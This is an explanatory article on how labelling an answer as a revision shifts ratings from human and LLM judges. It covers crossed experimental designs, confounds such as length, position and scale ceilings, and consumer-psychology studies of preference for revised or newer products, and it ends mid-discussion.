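# How Calling an Answer a Revision Changes the Rating It Gets

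## What the revision-label effect is and how it is measured

The revision-label effect is the change in a rating or choice caused by telling a judge that a text is a revision, while the text itself stays the same. A revision label is any statement or cue that conveys this, such as a heading that reads "second draft", a file name ending in "v2", or a line in a prompt that describes the answer as improved. The judge may be a person or a large language model (LLM), which companies and researchers now also use to grade text.

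Suppose a student writes a short answer on why the Moon has phases, and a friend edits it. A teacher reads both versions, one marked "draft" and the other marked "edited", and prefers the edited one. The editing may have improved the answer. But the teacher could prefer that version even if the editing added nothing of value, because she expects edited text to be better, because it is longer, or because she read it last. Getting the same verdict from a hundred more teachers would not show which explanation is right, since the edited text is marked "edited" every time.

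In *The Revision Bias*, Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues (2019) report eleven studies, the first with MBA students revising their résumés. They conclude that revising something makes consumers think it is better, even when it has not objectively improved.

### Judges, scores and choices

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores answers or chooses between them. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalize both tasks in *Justice or Prejudice?*. In single-answer scoring, the model receives an instruction $I$, a question $Q$ and one response $R$, and returns a number, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R)$. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses and returns a preference, $y = \mathrm{LLM}(I, Q, R_1, R_2)$. An experimenter can put a revision label in the instruction $I$, leaving the response unchanged, or in the response itself. Ye and colleagues consider scoring the more fragile task because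 context easily sways the score when the judge has no reference answer.

Teachers and editors constantly judge whether a rewrite improved a text. Developers make the same judgment when they evaluate a model that can correct itself, and when they assemble preference data, the records of which answer is better that they later use to train a model. Some systems also rewrite their own answers over several rounds, a procedure called self-refinement. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes production pipelines in which an LLM judge decides whether an answer passes or goes back for another round. The judge's prompt in such a loop can easily include a note that the answer is a revision, or even the previous attempt's score.

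Blinding means hiding from the judge which text is the original and which is the revision, so that the label can't affect the verdict. Measuring the label's effect requires comparing judgments of the same text under different labels, which blinding alone does not do.

Papers on LLM judges usually call the effect refinement-aware bias, the name Ye and colleagues gave it, but their definitions differ slightly. *BiasScope* (2026) defines it as inconsistent ratings for identical content with and without a refinement label. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, includes any tendency to rate responses differently depending on whether they are original, refined or accompanied by their revision history (the earlier draft and any feedback on it). This broader definition can include sound judgments, because a refined answer and an original are different texts and may deserve different scores. Even the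 narrower definition needs care in use, because one of the sample labels in *BiasScope* describes the text as polished by experts, and a judge may be responding to the mention of experts rather than to the claim that the text was revised.

### Crossing the text with the label

An experimenter can avoid the teacher's problem by presenting each text under both labels, so that the label no longer depends on whether the text was edited. This gives four conditions. The labels are true in two of them and false in the other two, where the original is labeled as the revision or the revision as the original. Here are some invented average scores on a ten-point scale.

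| | Labelled "original" | Labelled "revised" |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Revised text | 6.1 | 6.6 |

Write $Y$ for the average score in a cell, with the first letter for the text and the second for the label, so that $Y_{OR}$ is the original text under the label "revised". The label effect is the average of the two differences along the rows, where the text stays fixed:

$$\text{label effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{OR} - Y_{OO}) + (Y_{RR} - Y_{RO})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.5 + 0.5\right] = 0.5$$

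The text effect is the average of the two differences down the columns, where the label stays fixed:

$$\text{text effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{RO} - Y_{OO}) + (Y_{RR} - Y_{OR})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.1 + 0.1\right] = 0.1$$

A judge who sees only honest labels gives the original 6.0 and the revision 6.6, a gap of 0.6. The label accounts for 0.5 of that gap and the text for 0.1. The two effects add up to this gap for any four scores, because $Y_{OR}$ and $Y_{RO}$ cancel in the sum of their formulas.

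The average effect can hide differences between texts. If the last cell were 7.0 instead of 6.6 and the second were 6.1 instead of 6.5, the label would add 0.1 to the original text and 0.9 to the revised text, but its average effect would still be 0.5. Statisticians call this unevenness an interaction. An equal increase for every text suggests that the judge assumes revised texts are better, whereas an increase only for real revisions might mean that the label prompts the judge to look for improvements and find them where they exist. Anyone reporting a label effect should therefore give all four cells.

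The four cells also cannot show which label changes the score. The gap between 6.0 and 6.5 could arise because "revised" raises the score or because "original", which readers may take to mean a rough first attempt, lowers it. A third column with no label would distinguish the two. If the unlabelled original scored 6.5, then "original" would be lowering the score by half a point and "revised" would be having no effect.

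The same logic applies to pairwise comparison through a label swap, in which the judge sees both texts together, once with correct labels and once with the labels exchanged. If the labels had no effect, the judge would pick the revised text equally often in both cases. Suppose it picks the revised text 70% of the time with correct labels and 50% of the time after the swap. The midpoint is 60%, so the text itself accounts for ten points above an even split, and the label shifts the choice by ten points in either direction. *The Silent Judge* (2025) uses a similar test on LLM judges, but its labels give an answer's source (such as "human" or "expert") or date ("old" or "new") instead of marking it as a revision. Under its criterion, a faithful judge's verdict should not change with the label.

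A sound experiment also needs many pairs of texts, since a single pair may be unusual. Judging the same pair repeatedly is no substitute, because it adds no information about other texts. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable scores from eight models, but the scores covered only 20 texts, and they computed their margins of error by resampling those 20 texts.

### What weaker designs cannot separate

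Few tests of LLM judges run all four cells. The alternative that takes the least work is to score identical text with and without a label, which Kapetanovic and colleagues did as one part of their experiment. Judges scored each of 20 answers from 0 to 5, once with no note and once with a note saying the submission was a revision. Any systematic difference must come from the note, so the design measures the label's effect on those texts. It leaves open whether the judges reacted to the idea of revision or to the presence of any note, which a control note reading "first draft" would have addressed. Because no text in the experiment was a revision of another, the design also cannot show how the label's effect compares in size with that of real improvement, or whether the label works differently on a text that has actually been improved.

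In another condition, Kapetanovic and colleagues used a longer note that also gave an attempt number and a low score from an earlier round. They do not attribute the difference between the longer note and the shorter one to the earlier score alone, because the attempt number was added at the same time.

Another approach is to score a revised answer alone and then again with its revision history, as Ye and colleagues did with six LLM judges. The history shows that the answer was revised, but it also makes the prompt longer and includes the earlier draft, which may be poor enough to make the revision look better by comparison. Any of these could change the score. The comparison therefore measures the effect of showing a history, which is useful to anyone building a refinement loop, but it only loosely measures the effect of the label.

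The honestly labelled pair is the weakest design because it can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the label. It is probably also the most common, since it is what people do when they are not running an experiment. With the invented scores, it yields only 6.0 and 6.6. The difference could come from a text effect of 0.1 and a label effect of 0.5, or from a text effect of 0.6 and no label effect. The revision could also have made the text worse by 0.2 while the label added 0.8.

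### Length, position and visible edits

Other features of a revision can also change a verdict, and they do not all distort the same measurement. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports Google guidance that lists longer answers, the order of the options, and grammar or formatting among the factors that sway LLM judges.

Revising often adds words, which can distort the text effect. The label effect is not affected, because each row of the two-by-two design compares a text with itself. If the revision in the invented example is a third longer, its advantage of 0.1 may be a reward for length rather than for improvement. Researchers disagree about how much length affects LLM judges. Ye and colleagues found that padding an answer made some models favour it more and others less, while *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) puts the strongest published estimate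 of length bias at a correlation below 0.011 across 21 judges. An average that small could still include judges that lean in opposite directions.

Position is the more serious problem in pairwise comparison. People usually present the original first and the revision second, so a judge that favours either position will seem to favour or penalise revisions. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in LLM responses, ran each comparison twice with the order swapped to check whether judges picked the same text both times. Eight LLM judges failed this check 31.40% of the time on average, and the best judge failed 24.36% of the time. The remedy is to run every pair in both orders under both labelings.

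Whether the judge may declare a tie also affects the result. *Beyond the Name* (2026) used LLM judges to compare résumés and found that seven of nine models returned ties in at least 94% of pairs when ties were allowed. When forced to choose, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever candidate came first. In a test that compares two identical texts, a forced choice therefore creates preferences where there is no difference in the text, while allowing ties may hide a weak label effect. Randomizing the order makes forced choices usable, because the preference for the first position then averages out, leaving the effect of the label.

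Visible edits are harder to control because they undo the manipulation. Tracked changes and struck-out words show that a text was revised, whatever heading appears above it, and the wording can show this too. In an illustration from Ye and colleagues, the refined answer opens with "Upon careful review", which is effectively a revision label. If an experimenter presents that text as an "original", the judge receives two contradictory cues. Unless the experimenter removes such traces first, the judge gets only partly false information in the false-label cells.

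### Expressing the size of an effect

Half a point means one thing from a judge whose scores range across the whole scale and another from a judge who gives nearly everything a 6 or a 7. Cohen's d puts the two on a common footing by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. In the version that Kapetanovic and colleagues use,

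$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average scores with and without the note and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are their standard deviations. If the scores in the invented example spread with a standard deviation of 1, the label effect of 0.5 is a d of 0.5. For bell-shaped scores, about 69% of the answers labelled "revised" would then beat the average answer labelled "original". With a standard deviation of 2, the same half point is a d of 0.25.

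The choice of measure can change which judge appears more affected by a note. The longer note, which included a low earlier score, lowered Claude-4.5-Sonnet's scores by 0.706 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.411. Yet d was −0.44 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and −0.67 for GPT-4.1, because GPT-4.1's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 against 1.6. The change in points matters to someone who uses the scores as they stand, while d shows how far the note pushed the judge relative to its ordinary variation. A small shift can therefore produce a large d if a judge's scores hardly vary.

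When a score decides whether an answer passes, the pass rate may matter more than the average score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared LLM judges with human workers on a nine-point scale. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, came within 0.12 points of the workers on average. But its scores clustered near the pass mark, and it accepted 78.4% of the responses, while the workers accepted 61.1%.

A study that finds no revision-label effect in 20 texts should also report how large an effect it could have detected. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which looked for demographic bias in LLM decisions, argues that a null result is meaningless without this information. Its own bound on the rating advantage was 0.084 points, just below the 0.090 that earlier work had published.

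### Scales that run out

A judge who has already given an answer 9.8 out of 10 cannot add half a point because it was revised. The label may influence the judge as much as ever, but the scale has no room to show it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) contains a clear example of scores close to the maximum. Its LLM judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and answers known to be correct averaged 3.91. When the judges also received the correct answer for reference, the average rose to 4.90. A label that could have added half a point without the reference could have added at most 0.1 with it, and a researcher who saw so small a change might well have reported that the label did not affect the judges.

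A scale's ceiling can also create a false effect. The risk is greatest in a difference-in-differences audit, which subtracts one gap from another. Suppose a researcher scores an original and its revision blind, scores both again with honest labels, and attributes any growth in the gap to the label. Suppose also that the label does nothing, but the blind prompt happens to make the judge two points more lenient on both answers. Under the labelled prompt, the original gets 7 and the revision 9, a gap of 2. Under the blind prompt, they would get 9 and 11, but the scale stops at 10, so the recorded gap is 1. The subtraction gives a revision-label effect of one point, caused entirely by the ceiling. If the labelled prompt is the lenient one instead, the same arithmetic makes the judge look biased against revisions.

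Shifts in leniency of this size do occur. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* found that a fine-tuned judge scoring answers one at a time averaged 1.21 points above the workers' ratings, while a set-up with worked examples and several answers in a list averaged 0.65 points below them. A check on separate data gave nearly the same result.

Statisticians know this problem from other fields. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, notes that almost all existing difference-in-differences methods assume that effects add linearly, which does not suit ratings on an ordered scale. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, likewise call the method problematic for outcomes with a limited range, and Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data*, propose an estimator built for ordered categories. The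 objection concerns the arithmetic, so it applies to any bounded score, though none of these papers discusses revision labels.

Headroom matters most when the difference being measured is small. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) tested whether LLM-assisted peer reviews favour LLM-assisted papers. These reviews rated LLM-assisted papers 0.340 points higher than human reviews did, and rated papers by humans 0.244 points higher. The 0.096-point difference between those gaps was already weak evidence of favouritism (p = 0.058). If the LLM-assisted papers also started from lower ratings, they had more room to rise, which could explain some of the apparent favouritism.

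The two-by-two design is less exposed because its prompts can be identical except for the word "original" or "revised", which leaves little else to make the judge stricter or more lenient. But the scale's maximum of 10 can still distort the results. If the "revised" label adds one point to any text's rating, an original at 8.0 rises to 9.0, but a revision at 9.5 stops at 10. The measured average label effect is then 0.75 instead of 1, and the maximum creates a false interaction in which the label seems to help the original more than the revision.

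Researchers can guard against this by choosing texts that score near the middle of the scale and reporting how many scores are at the very top. Kapetanovic and colleagues partly did this by asking for answers of competent but unexceptional quality and regenerating any that were uniformly excellent. But they aimed for texts that would typically score between 3 and 5 on a scale that ends at 5, which leaves more room for a revision note to lower a score than to raise it.

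## Experiments on people shown originals and revisions

The main experiments on how people respond to a revision label come from one working paper by Ximena Garcia-Rada, Leslie John, Ed O'Brien and Michael Norton. Harvard Business School issued the first version, *The Revision Bias*, in February 2019. Its abstract, reprinted in Lewis (2019), *Department of duh*, describes nine studies. The later version, *A Preference for Revision Absent Objective Improvement*, has eleven. Both abstracts give the direction of each result but no sample sizes, rating scales or effect sizes, so they are evidence that a label changed people's judgments, but not of how much.

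The two versions overlap only in part. A dash means that the abstract does not mention the test.

| What the team tested | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| MBA students' résumés | Study 1 | Studies 1A–1C |
| Whether revisions attract or originals repel | Study 2 | – |
| Eating candy | – | Study 2 |
| Choosing a pen | – | Study 3 |
| Trivial revisions | Study 3A | Study 4A |
| Incidental revisions | Study 3B | – |
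| No difference between the versions | Study 3C | Study 4B |
| A revision that is objectively worse | Study 3D | – |
| Why the effect arises | Studies 4, 5A, 5B | Studies 5A, 5B, 6, 7 |

Some of the dashes may be misleading. The first abstract does not name the materials for Studies 3A to 3D, so they could already have included the candy or the pens. The later paper may also include the worse-revision study, even though its abstract leaves it out, perhaps for space. Still, the results that appear in both abstracts are safer to rely on.

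### The résumé study

In the first version's opening study, MBA students revised their own résumés and rated the quality of the result. The more the revised résumé differed from the original, the higher the student rated it. That pattern alone proves little, because a student who rewrites half a résumé may well improve it more than one who changes a date, and may also feel better about it after putting in more work.

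The study therefore also had observers judge falsely labelled résumés. According to the abstract that Lewis reprinted, they judged originals labelled as revisions to be better than revisions labelled as originals. Pride in their own work cannot explain this, since the résumés were other people's. Real improvement cannot explain it either, since that would have favoured the actual revisions.

Garcia-Rada and colleagues conclude that the students' high opinion of their revisions "was not justified". The comparison they report supports something slightly different. In the notation of the two-by-two design, the observers compared $Y_{OR}$, the original under the label "revised", with $Y_{RO}$, the revision under the label "original". Subtracting the text effect from the label effect gives exactly that difference, because the two truthfully labelled cells cancel:

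$$\text{label effect} - \text{text effect} = Y_{OR} - Y_{RO}$$

So the observers' preference shows that the label effect was larger than the text effect, but not how large either effect was. Here are three invented cases in which the falsely labelled original wins by the same 0.4 points.

| Label effect | Text effect | Original's lead with false labels | Revision's lead with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
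| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If the label added 0.9 to a résumé's rating and the rewriting added 0.5, the students had improved their résumés noticeably and were partly right to be pleased. If the label added nothing and the rewriting lowered the rating by 0.4, they had made their résumés worse, and the observers preferred the better document. This second case is possible, because people can clutter a résumé by working on it. A comparison with true labels would distinguish the two cases, as the last column shows, but the abstract reports only the comparison with false labels. The best evidence that the label had some effect comes from the paper's other studies, where people preferred the "revision" although nothing had changed.

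It also matters whether each observer saw one résumé or both, which the abstract does not specify. If observers who saw both still preferred the falsely labelled original, the label would have influenced them even though they could see the differences. An observer who saw only one résumé would have had no other version to check the label against.

The later version has three résumé studies instead of one, but its abstract mentions only MBA students revising, not observers. The label swap in the first version remains the key result about outside judges.

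### How close a résumé is to a written answer

The résumé study is closer than the others to what a teacher or an LLM judge does. The observers judged the quality of a text that someone else had written and actually revised. They had everything they needed on the page, whereas a shopper who hears that a gadget is an updated model has to guess what changed.

Comparing résumés with physics answers has limits. A revised résumé usually describes the same degrees and jobs as the original, so much of what makes it strong or weak stays the same. That probably keeps the effect of the new wording on ratings small, which makes it easier for a label to outweigh it. Revising a wrong answer to a physics problem can make it right, and a label would need a very large effect to hide that improvement.

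The other difference is the standard the judge applies. Reasonable people disagree about whether a résumé should be shorter or bolder, and without a clear standard, a hint such as "revised" can affect the rating more. It can affect the rating less when an answer has a checkable result, at least if the judge checks it. An essay on the causes of a war falls between the two.

Neither abstract mentions raters of essays, translations or manuscripts who learned which draft was the later one. Applying the evidence to a teacher marking second drafts or an editor reading a resubmission therefore means extrapolating from résumés. Experienced markers may be less influenced by the label because they work from a rubric and have seen many revisions that changed nothing. Or they may be more influenced by it because they asked for the revision and expect the writer to have followed their advice. The résumé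 result does not show which is more likely.

### Revisions that change little or nothing

In *The Revision Bias*, people preferred revisions that differed only trivially from the earlier version, and even revisions that were identical to it. These studies avoid the ambiguity of the résumé comparison because such revisions leave little or no text effect, or its equivalent for a product.

The study in which the original and the supposed revision were identical is the purest test of a label in the set, because no improvement can account for the preference. In the notation above, it measures $Y_{OR} - Y_{OO}$, the difference in rating between the same original with and without the claim that somebody revised it.

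Making a trivial change is more realistic than showing people identical versions, because real revisions are often slight. But it is a weaker test of the label. People told of a revision can usually find the change if they look, so they could prefer the revision because of the label alone or because they give the small change too much credit. Identical versions remove the second possibility, though people may still believe they have found a change.

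The first version also included "incidental" revisions. The abstract does not define "incidental", but the word suggests changes made for reasons other than improvement, such as a supplier switching to another material. If people preferred these revisions too, their preference did not depend on a good reason for the change.

Study 2 of the first version examined whether "revised" attracts people or "original" puts them off, which none of these comparisons shows. According to the abstract in Lewis, revisions were appealing "as opposed to originals being unappealing". If the result carries over to written work, a teacher who wants to remove the effect would have to take "revised" off the second draft, because relabelling the first would not help.

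### Candy and pens

The later version of the paper adds two studies in which people did more than read a label and rate an item on a scale. In one, people ate candy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in advice to businesses on product updates, says the candy was gummy bears labeled "updated".

Eating the candy matters because a label could easily raise people's expectations but stop influencing them once they taste the product. *The Revision Bias* presents the candy study as evidence that the effect occurs when people experience a product, which implies that the preference persisted after tasting. It is less certain that the preference would persist as well after a careful reading of a text. Few people could explain what makes one gummy bear better than another, so the label may help them interpret a vague sensation, whereas a reader can at least point to the sentence that improved.

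In the tasting, participants who heard that a candy was "updated" may also have guessed what the researcher hoped to hear and rated it higher to be polite. In the other new study, people chose between pens, which partly guards against this. A choice also does not depend on how people use a rating scale, since someone who would give every pen a 6 still has to take one.

Choices also have a weakness, because they don't show how strong a preference is. If two pens write equally well, almost any reason is enough to decide between them, including that one is a revision. So eighty people in a hundred could choose the revised pen while barely caring which one they got. A person may also want the latest version of a pen without thinking it writes better. The candy ratings and pen choices therefore complement each other, since politeness is a likelier explanation for the ratings and tie-breaking for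 the choices.

### A worse product with a newer label

In the studies of candy, pens and trivial changes, people lost little or nothing by following the label. The first version also included a study in which the revision was objectively worse than the original, and the effect still appeared. This seems to be the selfie stick experiment described by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in which most people chose a long stick over a short one. When the short stick was labeled "newer", twice as many people chose it, although nothing else about it had changed.

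The label can double the share of people who choose the short stick while most people still choose the long one. Suppose that 15 people in 100 choose the short stick without the label and 30 choose it with the label. The label has then changed the choice of 15 of the 85 people who would otherwise have taken the long stick, or fewer than one in five. The Chamber reads the study as a sign that customers are naturally drawn to updated products "even if they aren't necessarily better", but in this invented example 70 people in 100 still choose the better product.

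The experiment is also not a close test of revision, because "newer" describes a stick's age without stating that anyone tried to improve the older stick. Calling one stick newer also implies that the other is older, so the label could have worked by putting people off the long stick.

The people who switched may also have chosen reasonably. A shorter stick reaches less far but is easier to carry, and a shopper could suppose that the manufacturer had a reason for shortening it, or that the newer model has a better grip. Shoppers can use the label to guess at details that a product description leaves out, but someone reading a written answer has all of it and so has much less to guess. The selfie stick result is therefore good evidence that a label can compete with a visible disadvantage when people know little else about the product, but weaker evidence that a reader would prefer a worse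 answer after reading both.

In one study of why the effect arises, participants played a supposedly revised video game and were relatively uncritical of its flaws, which they could experience for themselves.

### When people prefer the older version

Some of the research the paper cites suggests the opposite. Smith, Newman and Dhar found that buyers of limited editions prefer early serial numbers, such as No. 3 of 100 over an otherwise identical No. 97, because an early number seems closer to the artist or designer. Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall found that people evaluate things more favourably the longer they believe them to have existed. Their participants rated acupuncture more highly when it was described as older, and longer existence also raised ratings of art and nature. In three experiments by Carney and Banaji, people tended to prefer whatever they had encountered first.

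These results do not contradict *The Revision Bias*, because a revision label combines several cues that can have opposite effects on a rating. It implies that somebody did more work, that this version is more recent, and usually that there was an earlier one. Age seems to count in favour of a medical tradition or a painting and against a gadget. A student's answer is probably more like the gadget, since few readers value a first draft for its age, but a poem or a famous speech might be different.

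The working paper's abstracts do not give the order in which participants saw the original and the revision. If they saw the original first, the preference for what comes first would have made the label effect look smaller than it is.

In *Essays on Information in Consumer Contexts*, Desiraju (2023) later ran four studies on how the frequency of a product's updates affects people who do not yet own it. Participants showed limited interest in the most updated option, again less than a general preference for revisions would predict. Their preferences depended on a reference point, either a figure the experimenter supplied or their own idea of how often such a product should change.

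Suppose one app gets four updates a year and another gets eight. If shoppers believe twelve is normal, both apps fall short, and the one with eight becomes more attractive. If they believe three is normal, both apps exceed it, and the extra four updates count for less. The numbers are invented, but Desiraju reports this pattern.

This was not a replication of the working paper, because both options receive updates and only the frequency differs. Desiraju also concluded that people treated the frequency as a feature of the product and not as a signal of its quality or of the effort behind it. That makes sense for an app, whose buyer will receive the future updates, whereas the reader of a revised essay gets only the finished text. But the result is a reason not to assume, without evidence, that people who prefer a second draft to a first will also prefer a sixth to a fifth.

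### One unpublished set of studies

The CV of Garcia-Rada (2023) lists two talks by John on the "revision bias", one in November 2016 at a meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making and another in June 2018. The working paper, *The Revision Bias*, followed in Harvard Business School's series and runs to about 44 pages. By September 2023, the editors of the *Journal of Marketing Research* had asked for a revised version but had not yet accepted the paper.

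The paper seems never to have appeared in that journal. Garcia-Rada's CV dated July 2026 (Garcia-Rada, 2026) lists it only among conference talks, not among journal publications or manuscripts under review. The publication list is a selection, so this is not proof, but it would be strange to omit a paper in a leading marketing journal. The only other manuscript under review in the 2023 CV, on sacrifice in consumption, was published in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in 2025. No other team seems to have published a replication of the revision studies.

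A paper can stall for reasons unrelated to its truth, such as a change of job or co-authors with other priorities, but it still lacks the final approval of reviewers who had seen the data and methods. That approval matters here because the abstract presents all eleven studies as successes. If the effect is real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, a common target when researchers choose a sample size, all eleven would succeed only about 9% of the time ($0.8^{11} \approx 0.09$). With larger samples and a 95% chance for each study, the figure rises to about 57%. An unbroken run of successes is therefore quite plausible if the samples were large. If they were small, the run would suggest that the team had also run studies that did not work and left them out, in which case the reported effects would be too large on average.

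The variety of materials strengthens the paper's case, because a quirk of one product could not produce the same result with résumés, candy, pens and a video game. But résumés are the only written material that either abstract names, so the abstracts give little evidence that the result holds across different kinds of text.

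## Why people take change for improvement

Garcia-Rada, John and colleagues (2019), in *A Preference for Revision Absent Objective Improvement*, attribute the preference for revisions to what people believe about revisers. On their account, people believe that anyone who revises something is trying to make it better, and then assume that the attempt worked. Because they expect a better product, they are less critical when they use it and find fewer flaws, which seems to confirm that the revision was an improvement.

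The first belief is usually correct, since few people rewrite a paragraph to make it worse. The second, that the attempt worked, is less reliable. A student reworking a physics answer means to fix it but can drop a minus sign. Studies 5A and 5B deal with these two beliefs, and the team concludes that people "overgeneralize" them, applying to revisions in general what is true of many. The second belief fits research the paper cites on self-prediction, which found that people forecasting their own behaviour rely heavily on their current intentions and often ignore what will help or hinder them in acting on those intentions. They may treat other people's intentions the same way, though that is an extrapolation.

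### Fewer bugs in an identical game

The third step concerns what people notice while using a product. Blanding (2022), in *Latest Isn't Always Greatest*, reports that in Study 6, people who played a video game labelled "version 5" enjoyed it more and experienced fewer bugs than people who played the same game labelled "version 2".

The bug reports are more informative than the enjoyment ratings, since a player could enjoy "version 5" more just because it feels good to have the latest thing. Fewer reported bugs suggest that the label also changed how players dealt with glitches, although they may have noticed the glitches and excused them rather than missed them. The difference would matter to a teacher, who needs to read second drafts more slowly if she overlooks errors in them, but needs a stricter marking rule if she sees the errors and lets them go.

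According to the abstract in Lewis, the first version of the paper also used the game study to test mediation, that is, whether players enjoyed the game more because they criticized it less. Such a test can't easily establish which came first, because players who are having fun may forgive a flickering screen. Comparing "version 5" with "version 2" also can't show whether the high number made players lenient or the low number made them fussy.

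A low number could well have that effect. Ed O'Brien, who worked on the revision studies, later tested how people rate a product after being told that a better version is coming. In the first of three experiments in *The "Next" Effect* (O'Brien, 2021), 806 people played an art game with deliberately ambiguous bugs, such as a paintbrush with flickering colours. Players who had seen a flyer for an upcoming "new and improved" version rated the game's bugginess at 4.36 on a seven-point scale, against 3.84 for players who had not (d = 0.43). They also enjoyed the game less, at 5.08 against 5.42 (d = 0.23). A flyer for an improved version of an unrelated game made no significant difference.

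O'Brien suggests that people who hear a better version is coming infer that something must be wrong with the current one. People who hear that a product has already been fixed make the opposite inference, and its flaws seem fewer to them. A second experiment, with a virtual-reality game, gives some support to this reading. Among people who knew that a better version was coming, those who also saw pictures of old games and thought about how far the technology had come rated the game's bugginess at 4.07, compared with 4.51 for those who did not.

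But only one of the five questions behind these scores is directly about bugs. Others are about how outdated the product is, how much it could be improved and whether it is as good as it could be. Someone who has just heard about a better version can answer those questions differently without having seen any more flaws. O'Brien also acknowledges that the data cannot confirm that people explicitly infer a problem and then look for it.

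Paul Cairns and Alena Denisova found a similar preference without using version numbers. In their first test, according to Nerdist, 21 people played two rounds of the survival game *Don't Starve*. Fortune (2015) reports that players heard that a random generator had chosen the map for the first round and that a new artificial intelligence system had matched the map to their skill in the second. They preferred the second round, although the game was the same. The preference reappeared when new participants played only one round each, under one description or the other, so practice was not needed to produce it. The description told players what the new system was supposed to do for them, so they didn't have to guess at anyone's intentions.

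### Doubting the reviser

In Study 7, Garcia-Rada and colleagues gave people a reason to distrust revisers, and people were no longer lenient towards flaws. This is their best evidence that intentions matter. Newness and effort don't obviously explain why the preference would weaken, since an update from a distrusted company is as recent as any other and may have taken as much work.

People who distrust a revision may doubt that the reviser meant well, as when a manufacturer changes a recipe to save money, or they may doubt that the reviser was competent. The first doubt undermines the belief that revisers intend to improve things, and the second undermines the assumption that they succeed. Suspicion may also make people harsher about everything, including the original. A cue that prompts distrust therefore supports the account only if it lowers ratings of the "revised" version more than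 ratings of the "original".

An open claim of improvement may itself make people suspicious. In an experiment at Ohio State University, 120 people tasted identical crackers and cookies labelled "new and improved", "factory typical" and "consumer complaint". Lab Manager's *How Labels Impact the Taste of Food* reports that the complaint label lowered ratings far more than "new and improved" raised them, and links this partly to scepticism about claims of improvement. People may be less sceptical of a plain "revised" because it sounds less like advertising, but the study did not test it.

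The first version of the working paper looked at a different condition, holistic processing, which means taking something in as a whole without examining its parts. Study 5A in that version measured people's tendency to do this, and Study 5B induced it, to see whether the preference for revisions grew stronger. The abstract presents both studies as further support but describes only what they tested. The idea fits well with the later account, in which readers expect an improvement because of their beliefs about revisers. Holistic processing would explain why reading the text does not correct that expectation.

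The label "revised" might even encourage that kind of reading, though this is conjecture. *Consumer Mere Newness Bias* (Jie and Li, 2015) mentions earlier work by Förster, Liberman and Shapira in which describing a task as new or familiar shifted people between global and local processing.

### Explanations that need no reviser

People may take the word "change" to imply improvement, regardless of who made the change. In *The implicit meaning of (my) change*, O'Brien and Kardas (2016) ran five studies asking people how they had "changed" over time. People thought of ways they had improved and neglected ways they had declined. Because these studies were about the self, they apply more directly to the MBA students who admired their own revised résumés than to the observers who judged other people's. If people also interpret "changed" this way for texts and products, the word should raise ratings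 even when the change was accidental.

Jie and Li separated newness from revision in their experiments. They asked 156 people to choose between two comic strips, both supposedly picked for their high ratings, and 72.9% chose the one that had come out that morning over one from a week earlier. In another experiment, 107 people bet on which of two die rolls was higher, and 74.8% bet on that morning's roll over one from the week before. Nobody had tried to improve the die, so beliefs about people who revise things cannot explain the choice.

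Many of these preferences seem to have been weak. When 45 students were offered two equivalent bottles of wine and allowed to state no preference, 56% did so. Another 40% chose the bottle that had left the cellar more recently, and 4% chose the other. Newness also seems not to have affected how people experienced the comics. All participants read and rated the same strips, whichever they had chosen, and those who had picked the new strip gave almost the same average rating as those who had picked the old one, 4.68 and 4.57 out of 7. The comparison is imperfect because people sorted themselves into the two groups. Still, the result contrasts with the video game, where the label did affect people's experience.

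Jie and Li found that 68.6% of people chose an older joke when told that it was slightly funnier, and they conclude that newness breaks ties but cannot overcome a difference in quality. Newness may still have influenced those choices, because the share might have been 90% without the dates. The selfie-stick experiment did compare choices with and without the label "newer", and Blanding reports that the label raised the short stick's share from 15% to about 31%.

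A revision label also implies work. Kruger and colleagues (2004) described the effort heuristic, in which people use the effort that went into something as a guide to its quality. In their experiments, as Desiraju summarises them, people judged the same paintings, poems and armour to be better when told that these had taken longer to make. If this heuristic explains why people prefer revisions, a tenth draft should impress them more than a second, and a two-minute revision should gain little. The preference for trivial revisions is therefore hard to explain this way, unless people overestimate the work involved.

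Desiraju's own data suggest that effort plays a small part, at least for product updates. In one study, 202 people learned that a type of product normally gets four updates a year, then chose between a target product and two alternatives. When the target had twelve updates a year, 93% chose it, compared with 57% when it had four and 27% when it had two. Perceived effort accounted for roughly a tenth of the effect, and perceived quality for between a quarter and two fifths. Effort could matter more for a poem or an essay, where readers can more easily picture someone working on it.

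*The Evaluative Advantage of Novel Alternatives* proposes an explanation based on how people learn from experience. People avoid options that have disappointed them, so they never find out when the disappointment was bad luck. Suppose a meal at a café is worth 4 or 8 points with equal probability, and customers return only if their first meal was worth 8. After one visit, their estimates average 6, which is correct. Half of them then stop coming and keep their estimate of 4. Of the half who return, one in two has a poor second meal and now estimates the café at 6, while the other stays at 8. The average estimate has fallen:

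$$\tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{4}(6) + \tfrac{1}{4}(8) = 5.5$$

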